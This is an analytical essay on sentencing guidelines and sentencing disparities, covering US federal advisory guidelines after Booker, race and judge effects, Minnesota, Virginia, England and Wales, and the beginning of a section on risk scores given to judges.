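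A change in the rules should be more revealing, since the crimes stay the same. In 2014 the Commission lowered the offence levels for most drug quantities by two, and the gap between drug sentences and the range then narrowed. The Commission took this as a sign that the guidelines had gained influence, but it may only mean that the Commission had moved the range towards what judges were already doing. Suppose the bottom of a range falls from 100 months to 80, and a judge had been giving 75. If she keeps the same proportion to the range, her sentence falls to 60 and the gap stays at 25 per cent. If she ignores the change and still gives 75, the gap shrinks to about 6 per cent.

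Anchoring may have legal as well as psychological causes. A judge must calculate the range first and must explain more the further she moves from it, while appeals courts may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. A cautious judge might stay close to the range for those reasons alone.

### The 2025 amendment

Until November 2025, a judge had to calculate the range, consider the departures listed in the manual, and then weigh the general factors in the statute, which include the defendant's history and characteristics. The third step had largely replaced the second. In 2025, when judges went below the range without prosecutors' backing, they did so by variance, which is based on the statutory factors, twelve times as often as by departure.

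The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Amendments in Brief* (2025) gives this decline as the reason for removing the second step. The Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Irizarry v. United States* had hastened the decline. Judges had to warn both sides before departing on a ground that nobody had raised, but the Court held that a variance required no such warning. Judges now calculate the range and go straight to the statutory factors.

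Two discounts remain in a new form. Cooperation can still justify a sentence below the range, and early disposition now reduces the offence level itself (National Law Review, *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines*, 2025). The Commission moved the deleted departure provisions to an appendix. Because judges may still rely on the same facts when they vary from the range, the Commission expects sentences to change little.

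The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 836* also deleted the manual's original introduction, which explained the purpose of departures. In 1987 the Commission had predicted that judges would not depart "very often", and it planned to revise the rules based on the reasons they gave when they did. The Commission still collects judges' reasons, but the manual no longer sorts them into encouraged, discouraged and forbidden grounds.

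In *The New Lawlessness in Sentencing*, Meixner (2026) objects that the amendment left judges with no guidance on a defendant's background. The guidelines measured nearly every aspect of the crime, but gave judges little guidance on how a traumatic childhood or untreated mental illness should affect the sentence, beyond advising them to disregard such things in most cases. Now that the Commission has deleted even this advice, Meixner argues, judges have complete discretion over half of the sentencing decision, much as they did when Frankel complained of lawlessness.

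But the old advice was a poor guide. Since *Booker*, the statute has required judges to consider the defendant's characteristics in every case, while the manual told them to do so only in unusual ones. Deleting the advice removed that contradiction. The Commission could still have replaced the advice with an account of which circumstances usually reduce blame and by roughly how much, and Meixner's objection is strongest against its decision not to.

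Early figures can't settle the dispute, and the overall rate is misleading. In the first half of fiscal year 2026, 59.1 per cent of sentences fell within the range, but early-disposition cases accounted for 5.0 percentage points of that. If an early-disposition discount lowers a defendant's range from 10–16 months to 6–12 and he gets 6 months, the Commission now counts his sentence as within the range, whereas it would once have counted it as a departure. Immigration cases had also grown to about 41 per cent of the total, and 82.5 per cent of sentences in those cases fell within the range, compared with 43.0 per cent for all other crimes.

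A better comparison is the share of sentences that judges set below the range without prosecutors' backing, which was 17.9 per cent in those six months and 18.6 per cent in 2025. This fits the Commission's prediction that little would change. But it doesn't address Meixner's concern, which is how judges weigh a defendant's background, because two judges can leave the range equally often while giving the same childhood very different weight.

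## Whether advisory guidelines widened disparities between judges and between races

To see whether differences in sentencing between judges grew after *Booker*, researchers again compared judges' average sentences in courthouses that assign cases at random. Over hundreds of cases, random assignment gives judges similar mixes of defendants, even in things nobody records, such as remorse, so researchers don't have to decide which facts about a defendant should affect the sentence.

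Researchers cannot assign defendants' race at random, so to measure racial disparity they have to choose which defendants to treat as similar. Their different choices have led to conflicting answers about whether *Booker* widened the disparity.

### Differences between judges in the same courthouse

Yang linked more than 600,000 defendants from 2000–2009 to the judges who sentenced them. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence, and after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, such a judge added 5.3 months. If judges' severity follows a bell curve, about one in six is at least this harsh, and another one in six is at least this far from the average on the lenient side. The gap between a judge one standard deviation harsher than average and one equally far on the lenient side would have grown from about 5 months to about 11.

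Those figures come from the 2013 working paper. In the published article, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), Yang used data on almost 400,000 defendants and again found that disparities had doubled. The book *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, as quoted in Heller's *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*, gives Yang's figure for the years when the guidelines were binding as 2.8 months. The difference from the working paper's figure is too small to affect the conclusion.

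Yang had expected the biggest change to come after *Gall*, because judges who leave the range risk reversal and *Gall* reduced that risk. Appeal courts reversed or sent back 36 per cent of the sentences challenged under *Booker* in 2006 and 26 per cent in 2008. Judges appointed after *Booker*, who had never sentenced under binding rules, also contributed by leaving the range more often than their longer-serving colleagues.

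But prosecutors may account for part of this disparity. If they settled the charges before the court assigned a judge, every judge in a courthouse should have had about the same share of cases with mandatory minimums. The shares differed, and when Yang left out cases with a mandatory minimum charge, the measures of disparity fell by almost half. Yang suspects that prosecutors sometimes learn who the judge is and then add such a charge through a superseding indictment, which replaces the original one. They have more reason to do this when the judge is lenient. Random assignment can show that a defendant's sentence depends on the judge, but part of that effect may come from how prosecutors respond to the judge.

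Ryan Scott had already found a similar change in Boston, in a study that Yang summarises. It covered 2,262 cases and ten judges who all served from 2001 to 2008, so new appointments could not explain the result. The judge's effect on sentence length almost doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the court's harsher and more lenient judges came to differ by more than two years on average. After *Booker*, some judges still sentenced below the range in about 16 per cent of cases, while others did so in as many as 53 per cent. Ten judges in one courthouse may not be typical, which is why Yang's national data matter.

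The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) followed the trend to 2017, using 143,589 cases and 413 judges in 30 cities. For each judge, the Commission calculated how far sentences fell above or below the bottom of the guideline range on average, as a percentage, and compared the result with the city's average. It left out cases in which a mandatory minimum overrode the range, as well as reductions for cooperation and early disposition, because judges had little choice in them. The U.S. Sentencing Commission reported these averages across the cities, in percentage points:

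| Period | Gap between harshest and most lenient judge | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to December 2007 | 18.2 | 5.8 |
| December 2007 to September 2011 | 23.7 | 7.7 |
| October 2011 to September 2017 | 27.6 | 8.3 |

For a range that starts at 60 months, the gap between the two extreme judges would have grown from about 11 months to about 17.

The table starts after *Booker*, so it can't show how much judges differed under binding rules. The gap also depends on just two judges in each city. The last period was the longest, which gave more judges time to reach the minimum of 50 sentences and made an extreme judge more likely to appear. The standard deviation is less sensitive to this problem, and it rose only slightly after 2011. The increase up to 2011 is more convincing, particularly because it is consistent with Yang's results.

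Large differences between judges have persisted since then. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, by the Syracuse University research centre TRAC, compared sentences from 873 judges in 159 courthouses between 2016 and 2020. In half of the courthouses, judges' median sentences differed by 16 months or more.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission concluded that in most cities a defendant's sentence "increasingly depends" on the judge. Nora Demleitner, a law professor who edits the *Federal Sentencing Reporter*, told Law360 in January 2019 that this conclusion was "melodramatic". Demleitner thought the Commission cared too much about uniformity and too little about sentence length. In the Commission's data, judges who sentenced outside the guideline range went below it nearly 21 times as often as above it. Berman argued in the same article that disparity had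 grown mainly because judges were trying to soften guidelines that were too severe.

Judges can become more lenient without the disparity between them growing, as Oklahoma City shows. The gap between its harshest and most lenient judges shrank from 32.1 to 6.9 percentage points, while the average sentence went from 1 per cent below the bottom of the guideline range to more than 19 per cent below. The city had only six or seven judges, so one retirement could have had a large effect, but the judges seem to have become more lenient together.

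Demleitner's criticism applies more to the remedy than to the finding. Suppose two judges both give 57 months for the same crime, and then one of them starts giving 42. Disparity has risen by 15 months, but no defendant is worse off than before. Still, defendants sentenced by the judge who gives 57 months now serve 15 months longer only because of which judge they drew. Making the guidelines binding again could close that gap by lengthening the shorter sentence. In a 2010 Commission survey, 75 per cent of federal trial judges preferred the advisory system and 3 per cent preferred the old binding one.

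### The dispute over race

The U.S. Sentencing Commission used regressions to estimate the racial gap in sentence length that remained after accounting for recorded facts, called controls, including the sentence that the guidelines recommended. In 2010 the Commission reported that Black men's sentences had been 5.5 per cent longer than those of similar white men before *Booker* and were now 23.3 per cent longer. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) recounts that an update in January 2013 lowered the second figure to 19.5 per cent. The Commission used the update to call for laws that would have made the guidelines nearly binding again. Its *Demographic Differences in Sentencing* gave a gap of 19.1 per cent for 2012–2016. The Commission had data on offenders' past violence only for 2016, and accounting for it barely changed that year's gap, from 20.7 to 20.4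 per cent.

The choice of starting point made the increase look larger. The 5.5 per cent figure comes from the period that began in 2003, when Congress had just told appeal courts to review departures strictly and when demographic differences were unusually small. In *Racial Disparity in the Wake of the Booker/Fanfan Decision*, Ulmer, Light and Kramer (2011) redid the Commission's analysis and, according to Yang, found no significant change in racial disparity in sentence length.

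Starr and Rehavi objected more fundamentally that the recommended sentence depends partly on the prosecutor's decisions. Suppose two men, one Black and one white, sell the same cocaine while carrying the same kind of pistol. The prosecutor charges the Black man with a separate gun crime but leaves the gun out of the white man's case. The Black man's sentence then starts at 97 months and the white man's at 37. If the judge gives each man the lowest sentence available, a regression that controls for the recommended sentence will find no racial disparity.

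Starr and Rehavi therefore joined records from four federal agencies and followed Black and white men from arrest to sentence, leaving out immigration cases. They compared men arrested for the same offence with similar criminal records and other characteristics. For 2007–2009 they found that Black men's sentences were still about 10 per cent longer. Prosecutors' first charging decisions explained at least half of that gap and perhaps all of it. Prosecutors were almost twice as likely to bring a mandatory minimum charge against a Black man as against a similar white man.

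Measured this way, the gap did not grow between 2003 and 2009, the period in which the Commission thought it had quadrupled. If anything it shrank slightly, though the estimate was imprecise. Starr and Rehavi also looked for a sudden jump in the racial gap just after *Booker*. Judges immediately began leaving the range more often, so if they were inclined to use their new freedom in ways that hurt Black defendants, some of the effect should have appeared right away. They found no such jump, though prosecutors briefly brought more mandatory minimum charges against Black defendants.

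Their evidence has limits too. The offence recorded at arrest is an imperfect measure of what someone did, and police decide what to record. *Booker* changed the law for every serious federal case on the same day, so there was no unaffected group to compare with. A search for a sudden jump also misses slow changes.

The Commission's result and Starr and Rehavi's can both be correct. In a hypothetical example, a Black man and a white man arrested for the same crime before *Booker* faced ranges starting at 100 and 80 months, and judges gave exactly those sentences. After *Booker*, prosecutors charged a little more evenly, so the ranges started at 90 and 80 months, but judges gave the Black man 90 months and the white man 72. The Black man's sentence was 25 per cent longer both times, yet the gap after controlling for the range rose from zero to 11 per cent. The Commission measured how judges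 treated the cases that reached them, while Starr and Rehavi measured what happened to people after arrest. The Commission's measure is relevant to whether judges treat defendants equally, but it can't show that advisory guidelines made the whole system less equal.

### Mandatory minimums, new judges and drug weights

Judges who want to treat everyone alike can still widen the racial gap when they gain discretion. Suppose a Black defendant and a white defendant both have a guideline range of 70–87 months, but the prosecutor has charged only the Black defendant with a crime that carries a 60-month minimum. Under binding guidelines, the judge gives both of them 70 months. Under advisory guidelines, a judge who thinks 50 months is right for both can give the white defendant 50 but can't go below 60 for the Black defendant, which creates a 10-month gap.

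Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012), in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, studied four changes in sentencing law over twenty years and attributed the recent growth in disparity mainly to mandatory minimums of this kind. They note that theory can't predict how more discretion will affect disparity, because judges may act on stereotypes but may also correct for biased prosecutors or for rules that fall more heavily on minorities. The Justice Roundtable's *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018), an advocacy fact sheet, faults the Commission for leaving mandatory minimums, charging decisions and the guidelines' racial effects out of its model.

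In *Free at Last?*, Yang (2015) found that the racial gap in sentences grew after *Booker*. Black defendants had been receiving sentences about five months longer than those of comparable white defendants, and the gap widened by another two months. It was larger among judges appointed after *Booker*. Yang suggests that earlier appointees had absorbed the habits of the binding system, though new judges may also differ from them in other ways. Prosecutors contributed to the gap by charging Black defendants with mandatory minimums that constrained the judge.

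Timing may explain part of the conflict between Yang's findings and Starr and Rehavi's. Almost none of the judges appointed after *Booker* were on the bench in early 2005, so a search for a sudden jump could not detect their influence. Yang's longer study period could capture it, but with a greater risk of attributing unrelated changes to *Booker*. Timing can't explain everything, since Starr and Rehavi found no upward trend through 2009 either. Their use of the arrest offence as the starting point probably matters more.

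*Federal Sentencing Disparity* (Rhodes, Kling and colleagues, 2015) found that racial disparity among male offenders grew between 2005 and 2012, after accounting for the recorded facts of the crime and the criminal record. But the study had no data from before *Booker* and did not try to estimate the ruling's effect.

Even drug weight, a seemingly neutral control, can depend on officials' choices. In 2010, Congress raised the amount of crack that triggers a ten-year mandatory minimum from 50 grams to 280 grams. Tuttle (2022), in *Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing*, found that the share of cases recorded at 280 grams then rose sharply, and more so for Black and Hispanic defendants. Dealers who knew the law would have had reason to stay just under 280 grams, so the pattern points to how officials built or recorded the cases. A regression that compares people with the same recorded weight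 would miss any disparity in how officials arrived at that weight.

Random assignment gives judges in the same courthouse similar defendants, so their racial gaps should be roughly equal, although it can't show how large the gap ought to be. Cohen and Yang (2018) found that the gap between Black and other defendants was 3.0 months larger under judges appointed by Republican presidents than under those appointed by Democrats, and that this difference grew when judges had more discretion. This is the best evidence here that judges' freedom affects racial disparity, because differences between defendants are unlikely to explain it. But the finding is about differences between judges, and the national average could barely move if racial gaps widened under some judges and narrowed under others.

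The evidence doesn't settle whether the freedom judges gained from *Booker* widened the average racial gap in sentences, though *Noise* treats the growth in disparity after the ruling as established. Black defendants do receive longer sentences than the recorded facts can explain, and the charges prosecutors bring account for a good deal of the difference.

### The Commission's latest figures

The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023) analyzed the sentences that more than 300,000 people received between 2017 and 2021, looking separately at whether judges imposed prison and how long the prison terms were. Black men were 23.4 per cent less likely than white men to get probation, and Hispanic men were 26.6 per cent less likely. Among those sent to prison, Black men's terms were 4.7 per cent longer than white men's, and Hispanic men's were 1.9 per cent longer. Hispanic women were 29.7 per cent less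 likely than white women to get probation, but their prison terms were 5.9 per cent shorter than white women's.

The new figure in this report, 4.7 per cent, covers only people who went to prison, so it leaves out the choice between prison and probation. The drop from 19.1 per cent in the 2017 report therefore doesn't mean that the gap closed.

The Commission concluded that the initial choice between prison and probation accounts for most of the demographic differences. That is true in percentage terms, but judges sent 94 per cent of these people to prison. If 10 in 100 white men get probation, a rate 23.4 per cent lower means that 7 or 8 in 100 similar Black men get it. Most of the two or three men affected would probably get short prison terms. A 4.7 per cent increase in prison terms for nearly everyone else likely adds more months in total. The Commission also lacked data on decisions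 by police and prosecutors, so the 2023 report doesn't answer Starr and Rehavi's main objection.

### Consistency and fairness

Suppose two courts sentence people who have all committed the same crime and have the same record. Each court has two judges, who give these sentences in months:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| First court, Black defendants | 60 | 60 |
| First court, white defendants | 50 | 50 |
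| Second court, Black defendants | 50 | 60 |
| Second court, white defendants | 50 | 60 |

The judges in the first court agree perfectly, so comparing their average sentences would show no difference between judges, yet Black defendants serve ten months longer. In the second court, the sentence depends on which judge a defendant draws, but race makes no difference if the court assigns cases at random. A binding rule of 55 months for everyone would eliminate the disparities in both courts. Enforcing a biased rule, however, would make judges agree while giving Black defendants longer sentences in every court.

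*Federal Criminal Sentencing* (Topaz et al., 2023) found that Black defendants' sentences averaged about 19 months longer than white defendants'. Demographic factors and elements of the guidelines together accounted for almost 17 of those months. Some of that may reflect real differences in the crimes, and some may reflect charging or rules that give certain facts too much weight. Either way, most of the gap could remain even if all judges followed the guidelines identically.

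More discretion can also make judges less consistent but the system fairer. When one judge rejected the 100-to-1 crack ratio and another applied it, their sentences grew further apart, but the first judge's Black defendants got sentences closer to those of powder cocaine dealers. *Second Looks for Sentencing Equality* makes a similar argument for letting judges shorten sentences that people are already serving. Judges would use that power unevenly, but they could undo some of the inequality that Congress and prosecutors caused.

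Such a departure helps only defendants whose judge is willing to make it. In 2010, Congress raised the crack threshold for the ten-year minimum to 280 grams, which cut the ratio to about 18 to 1. This change applied in every courtroom, including those of judges who had never departed from the old ratio.

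## Guidelines of different strength in Minnesota, Virginia, and England and Wales

US federal judges have worked under binding guidelines and then under advisory ones. Other jurisdictions vary in how closely judges must follow guidelines, whether they must explain departures, and whether those departures can be appealed. Minnesota's guidelines are presumptive, meaning that judges are expected to follow them unless they have reasons to depart. Virginia's are voluntary, and a sentence can't be appealed because the judge ignored them. Courts in England and Wales have a strict duty to follow guidelines, but the guidelines allow wide sentencing ranges.

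| | Minnesota | Virginia | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Follow the range unless there are substantial and compelling reasons not to | Review the range | Follow the guideline unless that would be against the interests of justice |
| Reasons for departing | On the record, with a report to the commission | In writing, on the worksheet | Stated in open court |
| Appeal | Either side may appeal the sentence | Departing is no ground of appeal | The defendant may appeal, and the Attorney General may challenge some lenient sentences |
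| Latest adherence rate | 71.5% (2024) | 81.4% (year to June 2025) | No comparable annual rate |

### Minnesota's presumptive ranges

Minnesota's guidelines, which took effect in May 1980, use a grid like the federal one. Each box recommends either prison or a stayed sentence, which usually means probation, sometimes with time in a local jail. It also recommends a number of months, with a range from 15 per cent below that number to 20 per cent above it. One box, for example, gives 24 months and a range of 21–28. A judge departs from the guidelines if she imposes 20 months in a case in that box, or probation where the grid recommends prison.

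A Minnesota judge who departs from the guideline range must state her reasons and send them to the commission. To sentence above the range, she normally needs a jury to find the facts that justify it. The Supreme Court imposed that requirement on state guidelines in *Blakely v. Washington* (2004), the decision that led to *Booker*.

According to the Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *2024 Sentencing Practices Report* (2026), judges departed from the guidelines in 28.5 per cent of 14,193 felony cases in 2024, compared with 13 per cent in 1981. The most common departure spared someone prison. The guidelines recommended prison in 38 per cent of cases, but judges imposed it in 24 per cent. Judges disagreed less with the recommended length. Among people they sent to prison, 81 per cent got a term within the range, 17 per cent got less and 2 per cent got more.

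Only 1 to 2 per cent of cases lead to an appeal against the sentence, partly because the two sides often want the same departure from the guidelines. When judges gave probation instead of the recommended prison term, prosecutors had agreed or not objected in 64 per cent of cases. Courts recorded an objection from the prosecutor in 14 per cent, and often recorded no position. The right to appeal can restrain a judge who departs without the parties' agreement, but it has little effect when both sides are satisfied with the sentence.

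The right to appeal has not made practice uniform across the state either. In the district that includes Minneapolis, 31 per cent of prison terms fell below the range, compared with 6 per cent in the districts that include Rochester, Duluth and Bemidji. The Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission cautions that districts differ in their crimes, defendants' records and plea bargaining, so judges may account for only part of the gap.

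### Virginia's voluntary ranges

In Virginia, a prosecutor or probation officer fills in a worksheet that produces the recommended range. The judge must announce in court that she has reviewed the worksheet and must give a written reason if she departs from the range. Pfaff (2006) explains in *The Continued Vitality of Structured Sentencing Following Blakely* that a judge's failure to follow voluntary guidelines is not grounds for appeal. Unlike a federal judge, a Virginia judge does not have to defend a departure before an appeal court.

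Virginia's judges followed the guidelines in 81.4 per cent of 17,867 cases in the year to June 2025, according to the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report*. They went below the range in 9.6 per cent and above it in 9.0 per cent. Compliance ranged from 63.3 per cent in Arlington to 89.7 per cent around Radford. Judges must explain their departures from the guidelines, but the Commission could not identify a reason for 621 departures, a little under a fifth of the total.

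Judges follow Virginia's voluntary guidelines more often than Minnesota's presumptive ones. Most of the difference comes from the choice between prison and probation, on which Minnesota's judges often depart from the guidelines. The two states are close on sentence length, with 83.1 per cent of Virginia's jail and prison terms and 81 per cent of Minnesota's prison terms inside the recommended range.

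Virginia's overall compliance rate also depends on how the Commission counts. Since July 2021, the bottom of the range drops if a judge finds that the defendant showed remorse, accepted responsibility or gave substantial help to the authorities. A minimum of three years or less drops to zero, and a higher minimum is halved. If a judge makes this finding in a case where the range began at 24 months, any shorter sentence, including probation, counts as following the guideline.

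Judges used this rule in 17.8 per cent of cases. In just over half of those, or about 9 per cent of all cases, the sentence would otherwise have counted as a departure. If judges had imposed the same sentences without the rule, the adherence rate would have been about 72 per cent, almost the same as Minnesota's, and sentences below the range would have outnumbered those above it by about two to one. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission takes the near-equal numbers of sentences above and below the range as a sign that its ranges still suit typical cases, but much of that balance comes from the 2021 rule.

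### The duty to follow guidelines in England and Wales

The Sentencing Council, an independent body, writes the guidelines for England and Wales. Its consultation paper *Miscellaneous amendments to sentencing guidelines 2026* (2026) states that courts "must follow" them. The Sentencing Act 2020 makes an exception where following them would be contrary to the interests of justice, and a court that uses the exception has to explain why.

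The duty in England and Wales is less strict than it sounds beside Minnesota's rule. It requires the court only to stay within the offence range, which covers every version of the crime from the mildest to the gravest. For street robbery, the range runs from a community order, which is served outside prison, to 12 years in prison. The guideline divides it into categories according to the harm done and the offender's blame, each with a starting point and a narrower range. The court must decide which category fits best, but it can go outside that category's range as long as it stays within the offence range.

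From 2010 to 2015 the Council asked Crown Court judges, who try the more serious cases, to complete a form for each sentence. It now collects data periodically instead of continuously. The Sentencing Council (2025) planned a collection for 2026 that would cover magistrates' courts, which handle the less serious cases, and every Crown Court location.

### How a wide range produces high adherence

Suppose that, without guidelines, five judges would sentence the same robber to 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 months. One jurisdiction adopts a range of 12–72 months, which allows all five sentences. Another recommends 40 months and uses Minnesota's formula, which gives a range of 34–48 months. There, the judges who preferred 30 and 50 months move to 34 and 48. The judges who preferred 20 and 60 still depart from the range, but by less than they would have liked, because they have to justify the difference.

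| Range | Sentences in months | Adherence rate | Gap between harshest and mildest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–72 months | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 100% | 40 months |
| 34–48 months | 30, 34, 40, 48, 52 | 60% | 22 months |

The wide range gets perfect adherence without changing a single sentence. The narrow one gets a much lower rate while almost halving the gap.

The width of the range has a large effect on Minnesota's adherence rate. Of the people sent to prison in 2024, 28 per cent got exactly the recommended number of months, 35 per cent got a term in the lower part of the range and 18 per cent got one in the upper part, which makes the adherence rate on length 81 per cent. If the range had been just the recommended number and judges had imposed the same terms, the rate would have been 28 per cent.

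Minnesota widened its ranges to their present size in 2005, in response to *Blakely*. The share of prison terms above the range peaked at 12 per cent in 2000 and later settled at about 2 per cent. The wider range must account for some of that fall, because some sentences that would have been departures now fall within it. The Minnesota Sentencing Guidelines Commission also credits the jury requirement and increases in the recommended sentences.

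Where Virginia's guidelines recommended more than six months and the judge stayed within the range, 76 per cent of sentences fell below the midpoint and 17 per cent above it. The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission says its ranges are deliberately "relatively broad" so that judges can exercise discretion and still be in agreement with the guidelines. The adherence rate doesn't measure how evenly judges use that discretion.

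### Pfaff's comparison of voluntary and presumptive guidelines

A better test is whether sentences for the same crime moved closer together after a state adopted guidelines. Pfaff tested this with prison records from fourteen states for 1989–2000. Virginia and Missouri adopted voluntary guidelines during those years, and Ohio and Michigan adopted presumptive ones. Four more states had guidelines or similar rules throughout, and six had none.

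For each prisoner, Pfaff measured the distance between the sentence and the state's average for that offence in that year. If the average for arson was ten years, sentences of three and seventeen years would each be seven years away. Pfaff then estimated how much this distance shrank when a state adopted guidelines, accounting for lasting differences between states, national changes from year to year and the type of offence.

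| Estimated fall in distance from the average | Voluntary | Presumptive |
|---|---|---|
| Property crime, all fourteen states | 21% | 54% |
| Violent crime, all fourteen states | 35% | 57% |
| Violent crime, only the four adopting states | 9% | 39% |
| Violent crime, all fourteen states, corrected for trends | 9% | 10–18% |

In some states, sentences were already converging before the guidelines took effect, so a simple comparison wrongly credits the guidelines with that change. The last row of the table matters most because it shows that most of the estimated effect disappeared once Pfaff allowed for each state's own trend. Of the table's four estimates for voluntary guidelines, only the 35 per cent is statistically significant.

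The larger percentages are also somewhat too high. Pfaff uses a logarithmic model and reads its coefficients directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. The exact conversion gives falls of about 29 and 43.5 per cent for violent crime, rather than 35 and 57 per cent.

Even the ranking of voluntary and presumptive guidelines is uncertain. Measured in months, with Pfaff's fullest correction for trends, the distance fell by 6.6 months under voluntary guidelines and 3.3 under presumptive ones. But the voluntary estimate was so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero. It also came almost entirely from Virginia, where the distance fell by about 12 months, while in Missouri the distance rose slightly.

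The records did not include criminal history, so the study counted a longer sentence for a repeat offender as inconsistency. They also covered only people sent to prison, which leaves out the decision whether to imprison someone, where Minnesota's judges now depart from the guidelines most often. California supplied nearly half of the violent cases.

Some of Virginia's apparent gain in consistency may be due to shorter sentences. The state abolished parole in the same reform that produced its 1995 guidelines, and Pfaff found that the sentences judges announced there became shorter. If every sentence is cut in half, the average difference between sentences is halved too, even though judges disagree as much as before in proportion.

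Pfaff also tested whether guidelines reduced racial gaps. For violent crimes, Black prisoners' sentences were about 11 months longer, and voluntary guidelines appeared to remove 72 per cent of that difference. Correcting for trends reduced this to about a third, and neither estimate was statistically significant. Presumptive guidelines appeared to remove the whole gap and slightly more. Pfaff thinks both effects are probably overstated, because guidelines also change how much a criminal record counts, and he could not separate that from race in the data.

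The study suggests that voluntary guidelines can probably make sentences more consistent and that presumptive ones probably do more, but it doesn't support a precise estimate of how much consistency a state loses when it gives up appeals.

### Why judges might follow rules that nobody enforces

One explanation for Virginia's high adherence rate is that the guidelines were based on past practice. For nonviolent offenders with no violent record, they recommend terms based on the time such people served before the state abolished parole. A judge who agrees with earlier judges about what a theft deserves will usually choose a sentence within the range without trying to. In a report required by a 2022 law, the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission examined how the midpoint for each offence would change if it were reset using sentencing data. Resetting ranges this way can raise adherence even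 if judges sentence as they did before.

Past practice can't explain everything, because Virginia's recommended sentences for violent offenders are up to six times as long as similar people used to serve. Judges there may also follow the guidelines to avoid annoying the legislature, which appoints them and decides whether to keep them. Guidelines had much weaker results for violent and property crime in Missouri, where voters elect trial judges. But the two states differ in many other ways, and Missouri's guidelines seemed to work better than Virginia's for drug crimes.

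The design of the ranges affected sentencing even when the method of choosing judges stayed the same. Virginia introduced voluntary guidelines in 1991 and narrowed many of the ranges in a reform that took effect in 1995. For a first offender who robbed a home with a gun and injured nobody, the gap between the lowest and highest recommended sentences fell from over ten years to just over three. Sentences became noticeably more consistent afterwards. Judges' dependence on the legislature might explain why they accepted the narrower ranges, but it can't by itself explain why consistency improved when it did.

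Pfaff suggests two more reasons. Legislatures can threaten to make voluntary guidelines stricter, as Maryland's once did. Guidelines also inform judges who want to be consistent but don't know what their colleagues do, and they let those colleagues notice whose sentences differ. In the Second Circuit experiment, a recommendation from a fictitious probation officer had no detectable effect, but a statewide range that every judge uses may influence judges more than one stranger's opinion.

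Plea bargaining complicates all these explanations. Plea agreements were among the reasons Virginia's judges cited most often for sentencing both below and above the range. Many sentences within the range presumably reflect deals too, as in the federal system. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare individual judges, such as those facing reappointment soon and those who had just secured it, but Pfaff's data did not identify the judge.

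### The 2025 dispute over pre-sentence reports

A judge who dislikes a guideline can depart from it in one case, but a government has to change it for every case, as the UK government did in 2025.

The dispute concerned pre-sentence reports, in which probation officers record facts about an offender that the court might not otherwise learn. On March 5, 2025, the Sentencing Council published a revised guideline, due to take effect on April 1, on when to impose community and prison sentences. It said courts should "normally" request a report for offenders in certain groups, including ethnic, cultural and faith minorities.

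*Changes to sentencing guidelines prevent PSRs reference personal characteristics*, in Today's Family Lawyer, reports that the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, formally objected to the guideline. In its press release *New law to ensure fairness for all in court*, the government argued that the guideline risked giving people different access to pre-sentence reports based on their race and religion. A report can give a judge reasons for leniency, so a rule about who normally gets one could affect sentences even though the guideline did not tell courts to give anyone a shorter sentence.

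Supporters of the guideline feared that without it judges would know too little about the people before them. Working Chance's *A step backward* argued that banning such guidance would detach sentencing from the offender's circumstances. Courts may still request a report in any individual case, which weakens this objection. The law removed a default, and its effect depends on how often judges would have ordered the report anyway. The government's objection also has a limit, because giving everyone the same formal access to reports does not ensure that courts order them equally often for similar defendants.

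UK Parliament's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Act 2025* (2025) became law on June 19, about fifteen weeks after the Council published the guideline. It bars guidelines on pre-sentence reports from including any provision "framed by reference to different personal characteristics of an offender". These characteristics include but are not limited to race, religion or belief, and cultural background, according to UK Parliament's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* (2025).

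Some members of Parliament wanted to go further. Westminster Brief's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* records a proposed amendment that would have required the Council to obtain consent before issuing any guideline on these reports. The bill left the Commons without it. In the Lords debate, also on Westminster Brief, one member had the opposite worry, that later governments would cite the open-ended list as a precedent for further bans.

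The 2025 Act restricted what the Council may write on one subject and did not affect its other guidelines. Parliament can also change guidelines indirectly, by changing the law they must reflect. The Sentencing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on January 22, created a presumption that courts will suspend prison sentences of 12 months or less, so that the offender stays out of prison unless he breaks the conditions. The Sentencing Council's *Amendments to sentencing guidelines following the Sentencing Act 2026* (2026) explains that the Council had to revise three guidelines to match the provisions that took effect in March.

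## Risk scores given to judges in Virginia, Pennsylvania and Kentucky

In July 2002, Virginia added a risk score to its voluntary sentencing guidelines. Judges sentencing people for drug, theft and fraud offences received the score alongside the recommended range. It ranked defendants by how likely they were to commit another felony. Pennsylvania gave its sentencing judges a risk tool in 2020. Kentucky's judges were already seeing risk scores when they set bail before a 2011 law added a recommendation based on the score. In all three states, judges could override the tool.

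These are older, simple tools. An official fills in a checklist, each answer is worth a fixed number of points, and the total is the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most risk tools in use around the world use traditional statistics of this kind. They identified only one that used advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

### The cutoff in Virginia

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) traces Virginia's score to a shortage of prison beds. In 1994 the state set a goal of keeping 25 per cent of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, to make room for the longer violent-crime sentences that came with the end of parole. The sentencing commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to see which recorded facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years. It then assigned points for facts such as age, sex, unemployment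 and previous time in custody, and set a cutoff meant to identify the least risky quarter.

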